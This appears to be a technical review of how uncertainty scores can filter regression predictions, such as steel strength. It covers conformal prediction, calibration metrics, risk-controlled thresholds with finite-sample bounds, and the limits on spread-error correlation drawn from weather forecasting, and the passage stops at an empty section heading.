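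No method can guarantee the stated coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, a result that *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews. When features vary continuously, a steel's exact features will usually appear at most once in the data, and one measurement is not enough to estimate how much others with the same features would vary. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore treats the gap between stated and actual coverage for individual inputs as something to measure in each application.

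Calibrating each group of steels separately gives each group its own coverage guarantee, provided it has enough calibration cases. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, found that separate calibration brought only a modest improvement for predicted forces on atoms. They instead let the scaling factor vary smoothly with each atom's surroundings to bring the uncertainty scores closer to the actual errors, and gave up the formal coverage guarantee.

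Standard split conformal prediction multiplies every u(x) by the same q̂, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a filter that answers a fixed share of inputs still accepts the same ones. Only a factor that varies with the input can change the order. A version that omits the division by u(x) is useless for filtering because it gives every steel the same interval (±52 MPa at 80% for the ten steels), so a limit on interval width would accept all of them or none. The method also assumes exchangeability, which steels from a new mill may break, although weighted versions can correct for some changes.

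### The calibration curve

Correct coverage at 80% doesn't guarantee correct coverage at 50% or 99%, so the calibration curve checks all levels. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncertain of uncertainties?* how to draw it. The ratio Z is each error divided by its stated standard deviation. If errors are normal and the scores are right, 4.5% of the ratios should exceed 2 in size and 0.3% should exceed 3. The curve plots the observed share against the expected share at every cut-off, and perfect scores put it on the diagonal. The miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal, so 0 is best.

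Because the curve pools all predictions, uncertainties that are too small can cancel out ones that are too large. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated errors that matched their stated uncertainties, then multiplied the errors by 1.25 where the stated uncertainty was below 5 and by 0.8 where it was above 5. Each half on its own had a miscalibration area of 0.07. The two factors are reciprocals, so the halves missed the diagonal by the same amount on opposite sides, and the area for the whole set was close to zero.

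This fault would affect a filter more than the average suggests, because the filter accepts the half of the predictions with low stated uncertainty. In that half, 12% of errors fall outside the nominal 95% intervals, compared with 1.4% in the half that the filter flags.

The same thing happened with real models. Rasmussen and colleagues trained nine random forests, each on between 100 and 150,000 molecules, to predict logP, a measure of how a substance divides between oil and water. Seven of the nine had a miscalibration area of 0.01 or less on 5,000 test molecules, yet in all seven the low uncertainties were too low and the high ones too high. For the largest model, the fitted relation was actual error = 0.69 × stated uncertainty + 0.23. A stated uncertainty of 0.5 therefore corresponded to an actual error of about 0.58, and a stated uncertainty of 1.0 to an error of about 0.92.

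The area can also mislead because its calculation assumes normally distributed errors. For a model of ionization energies in metal complexes, the area was 0.07, which suggests a fault, but the variance of Z was 1.03, close to the 1 it should be whatever the shape of the distribution. A plot of actual against stated error showed that the low uncertainties were about right and the high ones were far too large.

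### Error-based calibration

That plot comes from Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, who proved that even scores unrelated to the errors can pass a coverage test. Their alternative compares only predictions with similar stated uncertainty. The scores are calibrated in their sense if, for every value of σ,

E[(y − f(x))² | σ(x) = σ] = σ²

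Exact values of σ rarely repeat, so the check uses bins. Sort the predictions by σ, divide them into N equal groups, and compute two quantities for each group j: RMV(j), the square root of the mean stated variance, and RMSE(j), the root-mean-square error. On a plot of RMSE against RMV, calibrated scores lie along the diagonal. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) summarizes the gaps:

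ENCE = (1/N) Σⱼ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j)

With the ten steels in two groups:

| Steels | RMV (MPa) | RMSE (MPa) | Relative gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–5 | 12.6 | 24.3 | 93% |
| 6–10 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 7% |

The ENCE is 50%, and nearly all of it comes from the low-score group, which a filter would accept. That group's gap between RMSE and RMV comes entirely from steel 4. Without steel 4, the RMSE would be 8.0 and the RMV 12.2, so the scores would look too large.

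A model that gives every prediction the same σ can have an ENCE of zero if σ equals the overall root-mean-square error, but a constant σ is useless for filtering. Levi and colleagues therefore also use the coefficient of variation of the σ values (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is 0 for the constant σ and 0.65 for the ten steels. A high coefficient isn't enough by itself, because random σ values can also vary widely. But if the ENCE is also low, the size of the errors does differ between groups as the σ values indicate.

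ENCE values from different studies are hard to compare. Harris and colleagues note that for well-calibrated scores the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. This happens because smaller bins have noisier RMSEs. For 1,000 predictions with normally distributed errors, perfectly calibrated scores would have an ENCE of about 6% with 10 bins and 11% with 40. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses 15 bins for every method, which keeps comparisons within the study fair. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) also uses 15 bins, but its formula compares variances. If errors are 10% larger than stated, Levi's formula gives 10% and the variance formula gives 21%.

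### Rescaling the scores

If the scores are all too small or all too large, multiplying them by one constant can correct them. Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by the constant s that makes the errors on a separate set of measured cases most probable under a normal distribution. The resulting s² is the mean of the squared ratios Z².

They tested this on a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. The network learned to predict its uncertainty from a general image collection, and they fitted s on about 6,000 road scenes from the KITTI driving data. On about 1,500 other road scenes with 37,000 objects, the original scores were too small. Factors between 1.1 and 1.2 reduced the ENCE for the four box coordinates from 12.6–25.4% to 4.7–8.4%. A more elaborate method, which adjusts the whole predicted distribution, did better on two coordinates and worse on the other two.

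Multiplying every score by one factor cannot correct the random forests, because their low scores were too small and their high scores too large. For faults like these, Rasmussen and colleagues propose replacing each score σ with the fitted line's value, slope × σ + intercept, where the slope and intercept come from a validation set. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits the best non-decreasing step function from stated to actual error. Neither method reverses the order of two predictions, provided the line's slope is positive, but isotonic regression can create ties. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the actual error of its bin, can reverse the order of two bins if the one with higher scores happened to have smaller errors.

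### Average and local calibration

A check that pools all predictions tests only average calibration. Pernot divides local calibration into consistency and adaptivity. Consistency, which the ENCE tests, means that the scores are right at every level of stated uncertainty. Adaptivity means that they are right for every kind of input. Suppose predictions of steel strength with a stated σ of 14 MPa have a root-mean-square error of 14 MPa overall, but 19 MPa for the half of the steels with high carbon and 6 MPa for the rest. These scores are consistent, so binning by σ would show no problem, but they are too small for an engineer who buys only high-carbon steel. Binning by carbon content would reveal this.

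Even average calibration can be hard to establish. One test compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance, and another checks whether the mean of Z² is 1, where Z is the error divided by its stated uncertainty. The first test does not depend on which uncertainty belongs to which error. When Pernot shuffled the uncertainties among 5,000 simulated cases, the ratio of the two means was still 0.98, while the variance of Z rose to 53.8.

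Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both tests to nine published sets of chemical and materials predictions whose scores had already been recalibrated. The tests disagreed on five of the nine, and agreed on only 14 of 33 further data sets. The main cause of disagreement was heavy tails, meaning that a few errors or stated uncertainties were far larger than the rest and dominated the averages of squares. Heavy tails also made confidence intervals too unreliable to reveal the problem. In simulations with perfectly calibrated scores and the heaviest error tails, nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value only about 65% of the time.

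Pernot found the Z² test more dependable, though still unreliable when Z has heavy tails, and expects the ENCE and fitted scaling factors to have the same problem. It can be severe. For all ten steels, the best single factor is 1.45, which would raise every score by 45%. Without steel 4, the factor is 0.89, which would lower every score by 11%. The rare, very large errors that are the main reason to have a filter also make the size of its scores hard to verify.

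### A filter that accepted nothing until recalibration

Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* how correct scaling can help a filter with a fixed threshold. They predicted how far the electrons of small organic molecules spread out in space, measured in squared Bohr radii (a₀²), using evidential regression, in which a single neural network outputs both a prediction and its uncertainty, σ. They accepted a prediction if 2σ was below 1 a₀², a limit they chose by judgement. If errors are normally distributed and σ is correctly scaled, at least 95% of accepted predictions should be within 1 a₀² of the reference value.

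None of the 13,083 test predictions met this condition, because the raw scores were much too large. The team then recalibrated the scores by isotonic regression on separate data, and 3,307 predictions passed:

| | Within 1 a₀² | Off by 1 a₀² or more | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 3,221 | 86 | 3,307 |
| Flagged | 8,240 | 1,536 | 9,776 |
| All | 11,461 | 1,622 | 13,083 |

Of the accepted predictions, 97.4% were within tolerance, compared with 87.6% of all predictions. The accepted set contained 86 large errors (2.6%), whereas a random sample of the same size would have contained about 410 (12.4%).

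The filter accepted only 25% of predictions. It flagged 72% of those within tolerance, and they made up 84% of everything it flagged. Much of this follows from the strict condition that a prediction must have a 95% chance of being within tolerance. A prediction with a correct σ of 0.65 a₀² has an 88% chance, so the filter is right to flag it. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how the effort of checking the 9,776 flagged molecules compares with the harm from about 1,500 large errors.

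The increase from 0 to 3,307 accepted molecules is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Isotonic regression doesn't reorder the scores, so a suitable threshold on the raw scores would have accepted the same 3,307 molecules, with the same 86 large errors. Recalibration let the team state the threshold in a₀² and know roughly what it meant, but it didn't make the filter better at separating good predictions from bad. It also required a set of known errors, which the team could have used to choose a raw threshold directly.

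Good calibration on average did not ensure a useful filter either. Garain and colleagues also recalibrated an ensemble of eight networks, which brought its calibration curve almost onto the diagonal. Its calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the single network. Under the same condition, the ensemble accepted only 37 predictions. The team attributes this to recalibrated scores that varied too little, a problem the coefficient of variation is meant to detect.

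In a second test, on different shapes of the molecule acrolein, recalibration raised the number of accepted force predictions from 3 to 4,546, of which 61 had errors above the tolerance. The raw energy scores were already closer to the right size, and accepted energy predictions rose only from 5,226 to 5,904. Of the 678 additional predictions, 35 (5.2%) had errors above the tolerance, which raised the total from 11 to 46. The additional predictions were close to the threshold, where about 4.6% of errors would exceed the tolerance if errors were normally distributed and the scores were correct.

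## The view that the accepted predictions need a guarantee

An engineer who uses only the accepted predictions can be harmed only by the large errors among them. On this view, the threshold should be set directly from those errors, and the uncertainty score matters only as a way to limit them. The engineer decides what share of accepted predictions may be off by more than 40 MPa, say 5%, and looks for a threshold that keeps the share within that limit with a stated confidence.

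Ranking predictions well by uncertainty does not by itself limit the share of large errors among the accepted ones, and that share remains uncertain even if the uncertainty scores match the typical size of the errors. If the errors in a group of steels have a standard deviation of 20 MPa, 4.6% of them exceed 40 MPa under a normal distribution, but under other distributions the share can be almost 25%. Counting the large errors on held-out steels avoids any assumption about the distribution's shape.

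*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers classifiers that must accept a fixed share of cases or that incur a penalty for each rejection, and adds a "bounded-improvement" model. That model accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping their error within a set limit, which is the aim here.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) develops the version for regression in which each rejection carries a penalty. The penalty can vary between cases, so it can be higher for a steel that is expensive to test. The predictor and a "rejector" are trained together, with a loss that gives more weight to the squared error when the rejector's score favours accepting and more weight to the penalty when it favours rejecting. The paper proves that minimizing this loss can lead to the same decisions as comparing the true variance with the penalty,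 without estimating the variance. But the method minimizes the total of accepted squared errors and rejection penalties, and sets no limit on the accepted error. With a penalty of 1,600 MPa², about a third of the errors on the noisiest accepted steels could still be above the tolerance.

### Choosing a threshold with a bound on the accepted error

The basic procedure needs measured cases that played no part in training the model or the score:

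1. Choose a loss, here 1 for an error above 40 MPa and 0 otherwise, and a limit on its average among accepted predictions, here 5%.
2. Choose a few candidate thresholds before looking at the errors.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted cases and the large errors among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate of large errors, with an allowance for trying several thresholds.
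5. Use the highest threshold that passes. If none does, accept nothing.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 such steels, and the model is off by more than 40 MPa on 100 of them. These figures are invented, but the bounds are exact binomial ones:

| Threshold (MPa) | Accepted | Large errors | Observed rate | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
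| 15 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 850 | 42 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.0% |

The engineer would choose a threshold of 30 based on the observed rates alone. But if the true rate of large errors at that threshold were 6%, a sample of 850 would contain 42 or fewer about 11% of the time.

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low. With five thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by five, so each bound becomes a 99% bound. With these bounds, the highest threshold that passes is 20, and the filter accepts half of the predictions. The strictest threshold fails, although its observed rate is 1%, because 100 steels are too few to show with 99% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

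*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests and describes a less wasteful correction, fixed-sequence testing. The engineer sets the order of the tests in advance, for example from strict to loose, uses the 95% bound each time, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most 5%. In the example, thresholds 10 to 25 pass and 30 fails, so the filter uses 25 and answers 70% of cases.

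The order of the tests matters, however. If two of the first 100 steels had large errors instead of one, the first bound would be 6.2%, and the procedure would stop with nothing approved. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, with the 5% divided among them. Starting at both 10 and 20 would protect against an unlucky first test, but it would raise the bound at 25 to 5.1%, so the filter would have to use 20.

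*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compared the two corrections for filtering the answers of language models. At its main target, no filter passed in any of 300 calibration runs with Bonferroni. With two fixed orders, a filter passed in 23 and 22 runs respectively, so more than 90% of the runs still had no filter to use.

The independence assumption can easily fail. The same study had an average of 4.74 answers to each problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 1,000 such answers carry about as much information as 370 independent ones. Errors on steels from one furnace batch could also be correlated, and a bound that treats them as independent would then be too low.

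Even a valid bound holds only on average, like the coverage of conformal intervals, so one type of steel can have far more large errors than the rest. The bound also no longer applies when new steels come from a different population.

### Errors without an upper limit

The loss used so far counts an error of 41 MPa and one of 700 MPa equally. An engineer may prefer to limit the average error instead, but regression errors have no upper limit in general, and a finite sample can't bound their average without further assumptions. For example, if one prediction in 5,000 has a huge error, a sample of 700 has an 87% chance of containing no such case.

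The methods in this section therefore need a loss with a known maximum. The simplest bound for such a loss, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

average observed loss + M √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of accepted cases, M is the maximum loss and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 700 accepted steels and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.051. Strengths in Boruah's data run from 225 to 1,190 MPa. If no steel or prediction fell outside that range, no error could exceed 965 MPa, and the margin would be 50 MPa, nearly three times the model's average error. Capping each error at 100 MPa cuts the margin to 5 MPa, but an error of 700 MPa then counts as 100.

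*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares the Hoeffding bound with an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the losses vary little. At the threshold of 25 in the steel example, the Hoeffding bound is 8.6%, the Bernstein bound 6.5% and the exact binomial bound 4.8%. Only the binomial bound is within the limit, and it works only for losses of 0 or 1. An engineer with few measured steels therefore has good reason to count the errors above a tolerance rather than average their sizes.

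Kotte tested the bounds on the outputs of language models, not on regression. The test covered 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with targets of 5% to 20% and an allowed failure rate of 10%. Scanning from strict to loose thresholds, Kotte could approve a threshold in 51 combinations with the Hoeffding bound, 72 with the Bernstein bound and 80 with a third bound, based on betting. None of the approved filters exceeded its target on the test data, but about nine combinations in ten had no approved filter.

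### Guarantees on average for regression

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives the most direct results for regression. The loss can be 1 for an error above a tolerance and 0 otherwise, or it can be the squared error if that has a known maximum. The guarantee requires exchangeable data and holds for any uncertainty score, though a poor score leads to fewer accepted predictions. The guarantee limits an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, whereas the binomial procedure gives 95% confidence in the one threshold chosen.

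A guarantee can limit either of two quantities. The "marginal deployment risk" is the expected loss per incoming case, with rejected cases counted as zero. The "selective deployment risk" is the average loss per accepted prediction, which is the accepted error. A filter that accepts one steel in 20 and is badly wrong on every steel it accepts has a marginal risk of 5% but a selective risk of 100%. Limiting the marginal risk suits a laboratory that has to keep its total loss under a fixed amount, but an engineer who relies on each accepted prediction needs a limit on the selective risk.

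The method uses the calibration data to compute an e-value E for each new case. E is never negative, and its product with the unknown loss L has an expected value of at most 1. The filter accepts a case when E ≥ 1/α, which keeps the marginal risk at or below α. To prove this, let A be 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. Then A ≤ αE, because αE is at least 1 for accepted cases and never negative for rejected ones. The marginal risk is the expected value of L·A, so it is at most α times the expected value of L·E, and therefore at most α.

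A simple count also controls the marginal risk of a filter with a list of thresholds. With n calibration cases and a loss of 0 or 1, a threshold passes if the number of large errors it accepts, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). In the steel example, a marginal limit of 3% lets a threshold accept up to 29 large errors. The threshold of 25 accepts 24 and passes, while the threshold of 30 accepts 42 and fails. The count includes no further margin for confidence, because the guarantee covers only the average.

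Limiting the selective risk is harder because the number of accepted cases is random. Bai and Jin limit it by comparing the e-values in a batch with one another, much as statisticians control the share of false discoveries among many tests. The limit applies to the average over batches, so a 5% limit would allow half of the batches to have a 10% rate of large errors if the other half had none. A batch with no accepted predictions counts as having a rate of zero.

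In their clinical example, a regression system predicts a health outcome for 50 patients a day and accepts the predictions likely to have small errors. On partly simulated data, the total squared error of the accepted predictions stayed close to its limit. That supports the marginal guarantee, but a limit on total error doesn't ensure that each day's accepted predictions are accurate on average.

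### Selective conformal risk control

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026), first posted in December 2025, describes a method for classifiers that gives each accepted case a set of possible answers instead of a single one. One threshold sets the minimum share of cases to accept. A second sets the size of the answer sets so that the average loss among accepted cases stays within a limit. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must not increase as the set grows. For example, it could be 1 if the set omits the true answer and 0 otherwise.

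Filtering first causes a problem for the conformal proof, which needs the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable. If the acceptance threshold comes only from the calibration cases, those cases have influenced the test they then pass, and the new case hasn't. Xu and colleagues offer two remedies:

- One variant includes the new case's score when it sets the acceptance threshold, which keeps the accepted cases exchangeable. The limit then holds exactly on average, but the system has to recompute the threshold for every new case.
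- The other variant sets both thresholds once. It assumes independent draws from one distribution, and its limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Reusable thresholds need a lot of data. Suppose the laboratory applied the method to intervals, with five acceptance thresholds, 20 interval widths and 1,000 measured steels. If the filter accepted 70% of the steels, the method could not guarantee a 10% limit with 95% confidence even if every accepted interval contained the measured strength, because the margin for sampling error alone would be at least 10%.

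The experiments used photographs in ten categories and retinal images that clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. With a minimum answered share of 70% and a loss limit of 10%, the reusable variant had average losses of about 9.6% on the photographs and 9.3% on the retinal images. The limits held, but the answer sets contained on average about 2.5 of the ten categories and 2.6 of the five grades. A doctor who receives about half of the possible grades learns little, so a guarantee on answer sets can't replace a limit on the error of a single prediction.

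Xu and colleagues also suggest searching for an acceptance threshold that gives smaller sets, but they note that their main theorem doesn't cover a threshold chosen this way. They leave regression to future work.

### Certifying the error and the answered share together

A filter that accepts nothing meets any limit on the accepted error. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore bounds three quantities at once. The accepted error must be below a limit, the share of predictions accepted must be above a floor, and the certificate reports a lower bound on the filter's usefulness, which is the value of the accepted predictions minus a penalty for the rejected ones. If no threshold meets both the limit and the floor, the procedure returns "INFEASIBLE".

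The accepted error is the total loss on accepted cases divided by the number accepted, and both are uncertain. Yu and Liu instead work with a single average, in which each accepted case contributes its loss minus the limit and each rejected case contributes 0. If the true average is zero or less, the accepted error is within the limit. The procedure computes an upper bound on this average at every candidate threshold and approves the thresholds where the bound is zero or less.

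The proof needs independent draws, a loss with a known maximum, and a list of thresholds fixed in advance. It also needs at least

n = 32 ln(32G/δ) / π

measured cases, where G is the number of candidate settings and π is the floor on the answered share. For the steel example, with five thresholds, δ = 5% and a floor of 40%, that comes to 646 steels. The laboratory has 1,000, but the procedure still returns "INFEASIBLE" because the margins on the accepted error are too wide. If the error rates stayed the same, it would take about 3,700 measured steels to approve the threshold of 20. The binomial count approves the same threshold with 1,000, though without bounds on the answered share or usefulness.

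The certificate also requires separate data for training, for choosing the candidate settings and for the final check. In a simulation designed to exploit reused data, the procedure broke its limits in 24.8% of trials, when at most 10% was allowed. It broke them in none of the trials with separate data. An engineer who adjusts the score after seeing the calibration errors therefore needs new steels to compute the final bound.

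The main experiments used three image classifiers and 33,000 photographs. With a 5% error limit, the certificate allowed the classifiers to answer for up to 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% of the photographs. An answer could be a set of labels, and the highest percentages came with wide sets, which rarely miss the true label.

A test on image segmentation is closer to regression because its loss, the share of pixels with the wrong label, can take any value from 0 to 1. With 4,000 photographs and a limit of 10%, the procedure approved a filter in 29 of 30 random splits, with a median answered share of 22%. None of the 29 filters exceeded the limit on test data. A Hoeffding bound approved no filters.

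On a smaller segmentation data set, the Hoeffding bound did better by 4.3 and 10.7 percentage points with two different models. That test had 1,500 images for the final check, fewer than the 2,712 the proof requires, and its loss, which was either 0 or 1, varied more. So the joint certificate is most useful with several thousand measured cases and losses that are nearly always small. Yu and Liu state that it does not cover heavy-tailed losses, so it excludes uncapped errors from many regression models.

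### The smallest share a filter can reject

Part of the cost of a guarantee is unavoidable, and Kotte gives a formula for it. Let m be the average loss with no filter, a the limit on the average loss among accepted cases, and M the maximum loss. If m is above a, any filter that meets the limit must reject at least

(m − a) / (M − a)

of the cases. To see why, let p be the answered share. Accepted cases contribute at most ap to the average loss, and rejected cases at most M(1 − p). Together they must add up to m, so m ≤ ap + M(1 − p), and solving for 1 − p gives the formula. The argument is simple arithmetic, so it applies to regression with a capped loss just as it does to language models.

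With m = 0.10, a = 0.05 and M = 1, the minimum is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. With M = 0.5, it is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. The minimum rises as M falls because each rejection removes less loss.

Real filters usually have to reject more than this minimum, for two reasons. The first is that the minimum is achievable only if enough cases have the maximum loss. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 and the limit is 0.25. If every loss is 0 or 1, a perfect filter has to reject one-third of the cases. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it has to reject half, because many of the rejected cases have losses well below the maximum.

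The second reason is that the score orders the errors imperfectly, which is the concern of the ranking view. If the score is unrelated to the errors, the accepted error stays at m whatever the threshold, and the only way to meet the limit is to reject everything. Among the 1,000 steels, a perfect filter could reach the 5% limit by rejecting 53 of the 100 large errors. The threshold of 30 rejects 150 steels to reach it, about 97 more than the perfect filter. Proving the limit with 95% confidence takes the threshold of 25, which rejects another 150. Measuring more steels would reduce the number of rejections added by the proof, but only a better score can reduce the number caused by imperfect ordering.

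The ten steels from the earlier example show how many extra predictions a filter may have to reject when it orders them poorly. Their average error is 24 MPa and the largest is 71 MPa. To bring the average down to 16 MPa, the formula gives a minimum rejection rate of 14.5%, which means two steels. Rejecting the two with the largest errors is enough. When the filter rejects steels by their scores, the average stays above 16 MPa until seven have been rejected, because steel 4 is the seventh.

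In Kotte's experiments, the unfiltered loss was often so high that no score could have helped much. On one set of factual questions, the models had an average loss of 80%, so a 10% limit would require rejecting at least 78% of the answers. Kotte also tried to improve the ranking by combining several scores. A common measure of ranking quality, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by only 0.004 on average, and the combined score never produced a guarantee where the individual scores had failed.

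## How well any score can rank individual errors

Even a perfect uncertainty score ranks individual errors imperfectly. The score describes the range of errors to expect, but each measurement reveals only one error from that range, and an error drawn from a wide range is often small. Ho and colleagues describe a Spearman correlation of 1 between uncertainty and error as perfect agreement and treat higher values as better. By that standard, which even a perfect score would not meet, the 0.58 for the ten steels is mediocre, and many published values are lower.

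Suppose the predictions for two steels have correct standard deviations of 20 and 40 MPa, and their errors are normally distributed. The second steel's error is still under 10 MPa about 20% of the time. The chance that the first steel has the larger error is (2/π) arctan(20/40), or 30%. With standard deviations of 20 and 22 MPa, that chance is 47%, so ranking the two steels by standard deviation gives the right order only 53% of the time.

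Rasmussen and colleagues simulated ten predictions with increasing standard deviations and drew one error for each. The Spearman correlation between the standard deviations and the sizes of the errors was 0.56, although every standard deviation was correct. It rose to 1 when they averaged 100 errors at each standard deviation. An engineer has only one error per steel, so a low correlation may come from chance rather than a bad score.

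### The limit on the correlation

Weather forecasters run ensembles of forecasts, often from slightly different starting conditions, and use the spread of the results as an uncertainty score. Decades ago, they found that the correlation between spread and error was disappointingly low. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, credit the explanation to Houtekamer, who showed in 1993 that the correlation has an upper limit even for a perfect ensemble.

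To derive the limit, we write each error as e = σε, where σ is the correct standard deviation for that case and ε is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The average absolute value of ε, written m, is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

1. Among cases with the same σ, the average absolute error is mσ. The covariance of σ and |e| is therefore m times the variance of σ.
2. The average of e² is E[σ²], so the variance of |e| is E[σ²] − m²E[σ]².
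3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

ρ = m √[(E[σ²] − E[σ]²) / (E[σ²] − m²E[σ]²)]

The fraction is always below 1, because m is below 1, so ρ can never exceed 0.80. How close it comes depends on how much σ varies between cases. Houtekamer assumed that σ is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with some standard deviation b. Then E[σ]²/E[σ²] = exp(−b²), and

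ρ = √(2/π) × √[(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−b²))]

| b | About two-thirds of spreads lie within this factor of the median | Correlation for a perfect score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.72 |

Under these assumptions, no other score computed from the same inputs can correlate better with the absolute errors than σ does. The highest correlation comes from each case's expected absolute error, mσ, and σ matches it because m is constant. New inputs, such as the furnace temperature, can raise this limit if they let the model assign more varied spreads.

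The highest correlation a perfect score can reach also depends on which quantities are compared. In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster give a ceiling of 0.80 for standard deviation against absolute error, but 1/√3, or about 0.58, for variance against squared error.

The shape of the error distribution matters too, because m is the average size of an error with a standard deviation of 1. For a uniform distribution, m is 0.87, and for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, it is 0.71. If every error is exactly +σ or −σ, m is 1 and a perfect score ranks the errors perfectly.

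*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) came close to this last case with artificial data in which each input had two possible outcomes, equally far above and below a midpoint. An ensemble predicted the midpoint, so the size of its error was almost certain but the direction wasn't. Its AUSE, the gap between its ranking of the errors and a perfect one, was 0.007. A second model predicted one of the two outcomes, so its error was randomly either very small or very large, and its AUSE was 0.58. The ensemble's errors were easier to rank, but its predictions were seldom close to either possible outcome.

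### Comparing forecasts with their own limit

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, tested the theory on ensemble forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. As the formula implies, how strongly spread was related to error varied from place to place with the day-to-day variability of the spread. They also concluded that spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small, which suits a filter because it only has to pick out cases with unusually large spread.

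Grimit and Mass put b at 0.3 to 0.5 for real weather ensembles, which corresponds to a correlation limit of 0.36 to 0.53. They note that many forecasting studies, using various measures of spread and error, generally found correlations no higher than 0.6–0.7.

A correlation is therefore easier to interpret next to the value a perfect score would have reached on the same cases. Hopson and colleagues examined European rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river basin at four lead times between one and ten days. To estimate what a perfect score would reach, they picked one member of each ensemble at random and treated it as the truth, which made the spread correct by construction. The actual correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, while those for a perfect score ranged from 0.49 to 0.68.

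Comparing each correlation with the value a perfect ensemble would reach at the same lead time is more informative than comparing the ranges. At one lead time the correlation was 0.33, against 0.68 for a perfect ensemble, and at another it was 0.36, against 0.49. The two correlations are almost the same, but the first is 49% of the possible value and the second is 73%. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) also recommends reporting the correlation relative to its theoretical limit, because the raw value depends on both the quality of the ensemble and the stability of the weather or river system being forecast.

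Another remedy is to average the errors of forecasts with similar spread, as in error-based calibration, which removes much of the chance variation. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) does this with ten equal groups of forecasts from ensembles of machine-learning weather models. If the spread has the right average size but carries no information about individual cases, the average error is the same in every group.

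### What a filter gains from a modest correlation

A filter only needs to flag a group of predictions that contains far more than its share of the total error, without predicting each error. This is possible even when the correlation between the uncertainty score and the error looks poor.

In the log-normal model, suppose the filter flags the fraction q of predictions with the largest σ. The share of the total squared error that it removes is

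Φ(2b − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. To see why, write σ as its median times exp(bN), where N is standard normal. The filter flags cases with N > z. Each case contributes an expected squared error proportional to exp(2bN), and weighting a standard normal distribution by exp(2bN) moves its mean from 0 to 2b. The weighted share above z is then Φ(2b − z).

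For q = 10%, z is 1.28. With b = 0.5, where the correlation is 0.53, the flagged tenth contains about 39% of the squared error. The other 90% of predictions contain the remaining 61%, so their mean squared error is 0.61/0.9, or 68%, of the original, and the root-mean-square error falls by about 18%. With b = 0.3, where the correlation is 0.36, the flagged tenth contains 25% of the squared error and the root-mean-square error falls by 9%. With b = 1, the flagged tenth contains 76% and the root-mean-square error falls by 49%.

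The effect on large errors can be stronger. Suppose the median standard deviation for steel is 15 MPa, b is 0.5 and the tolerance is again 40 MPa. About 4.9% of all predictions are then off by more than 40 MPa. Flagging the most uncertain tenth catches 55% of these large errors and lowers the rate among accepted predictions to 2.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged predictions are within tolerance, but this doesn't mean the score is faulty. They had a much higher risk of a large error than the others, but most were still likely to fall within tolerance.

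These gains are for a score that equals the true σ, and a real score will do worse. They also depend on σ varying between cases. If b is 0.1, flagging a tenth of the predictions reduces the root-mean-square error by only 2%, even with a perfect score. A laboratory in that position would gain more by improving the model, or by recording inputs that explain the errors, than by refining the score.

### The rank correlation expected from a correct score

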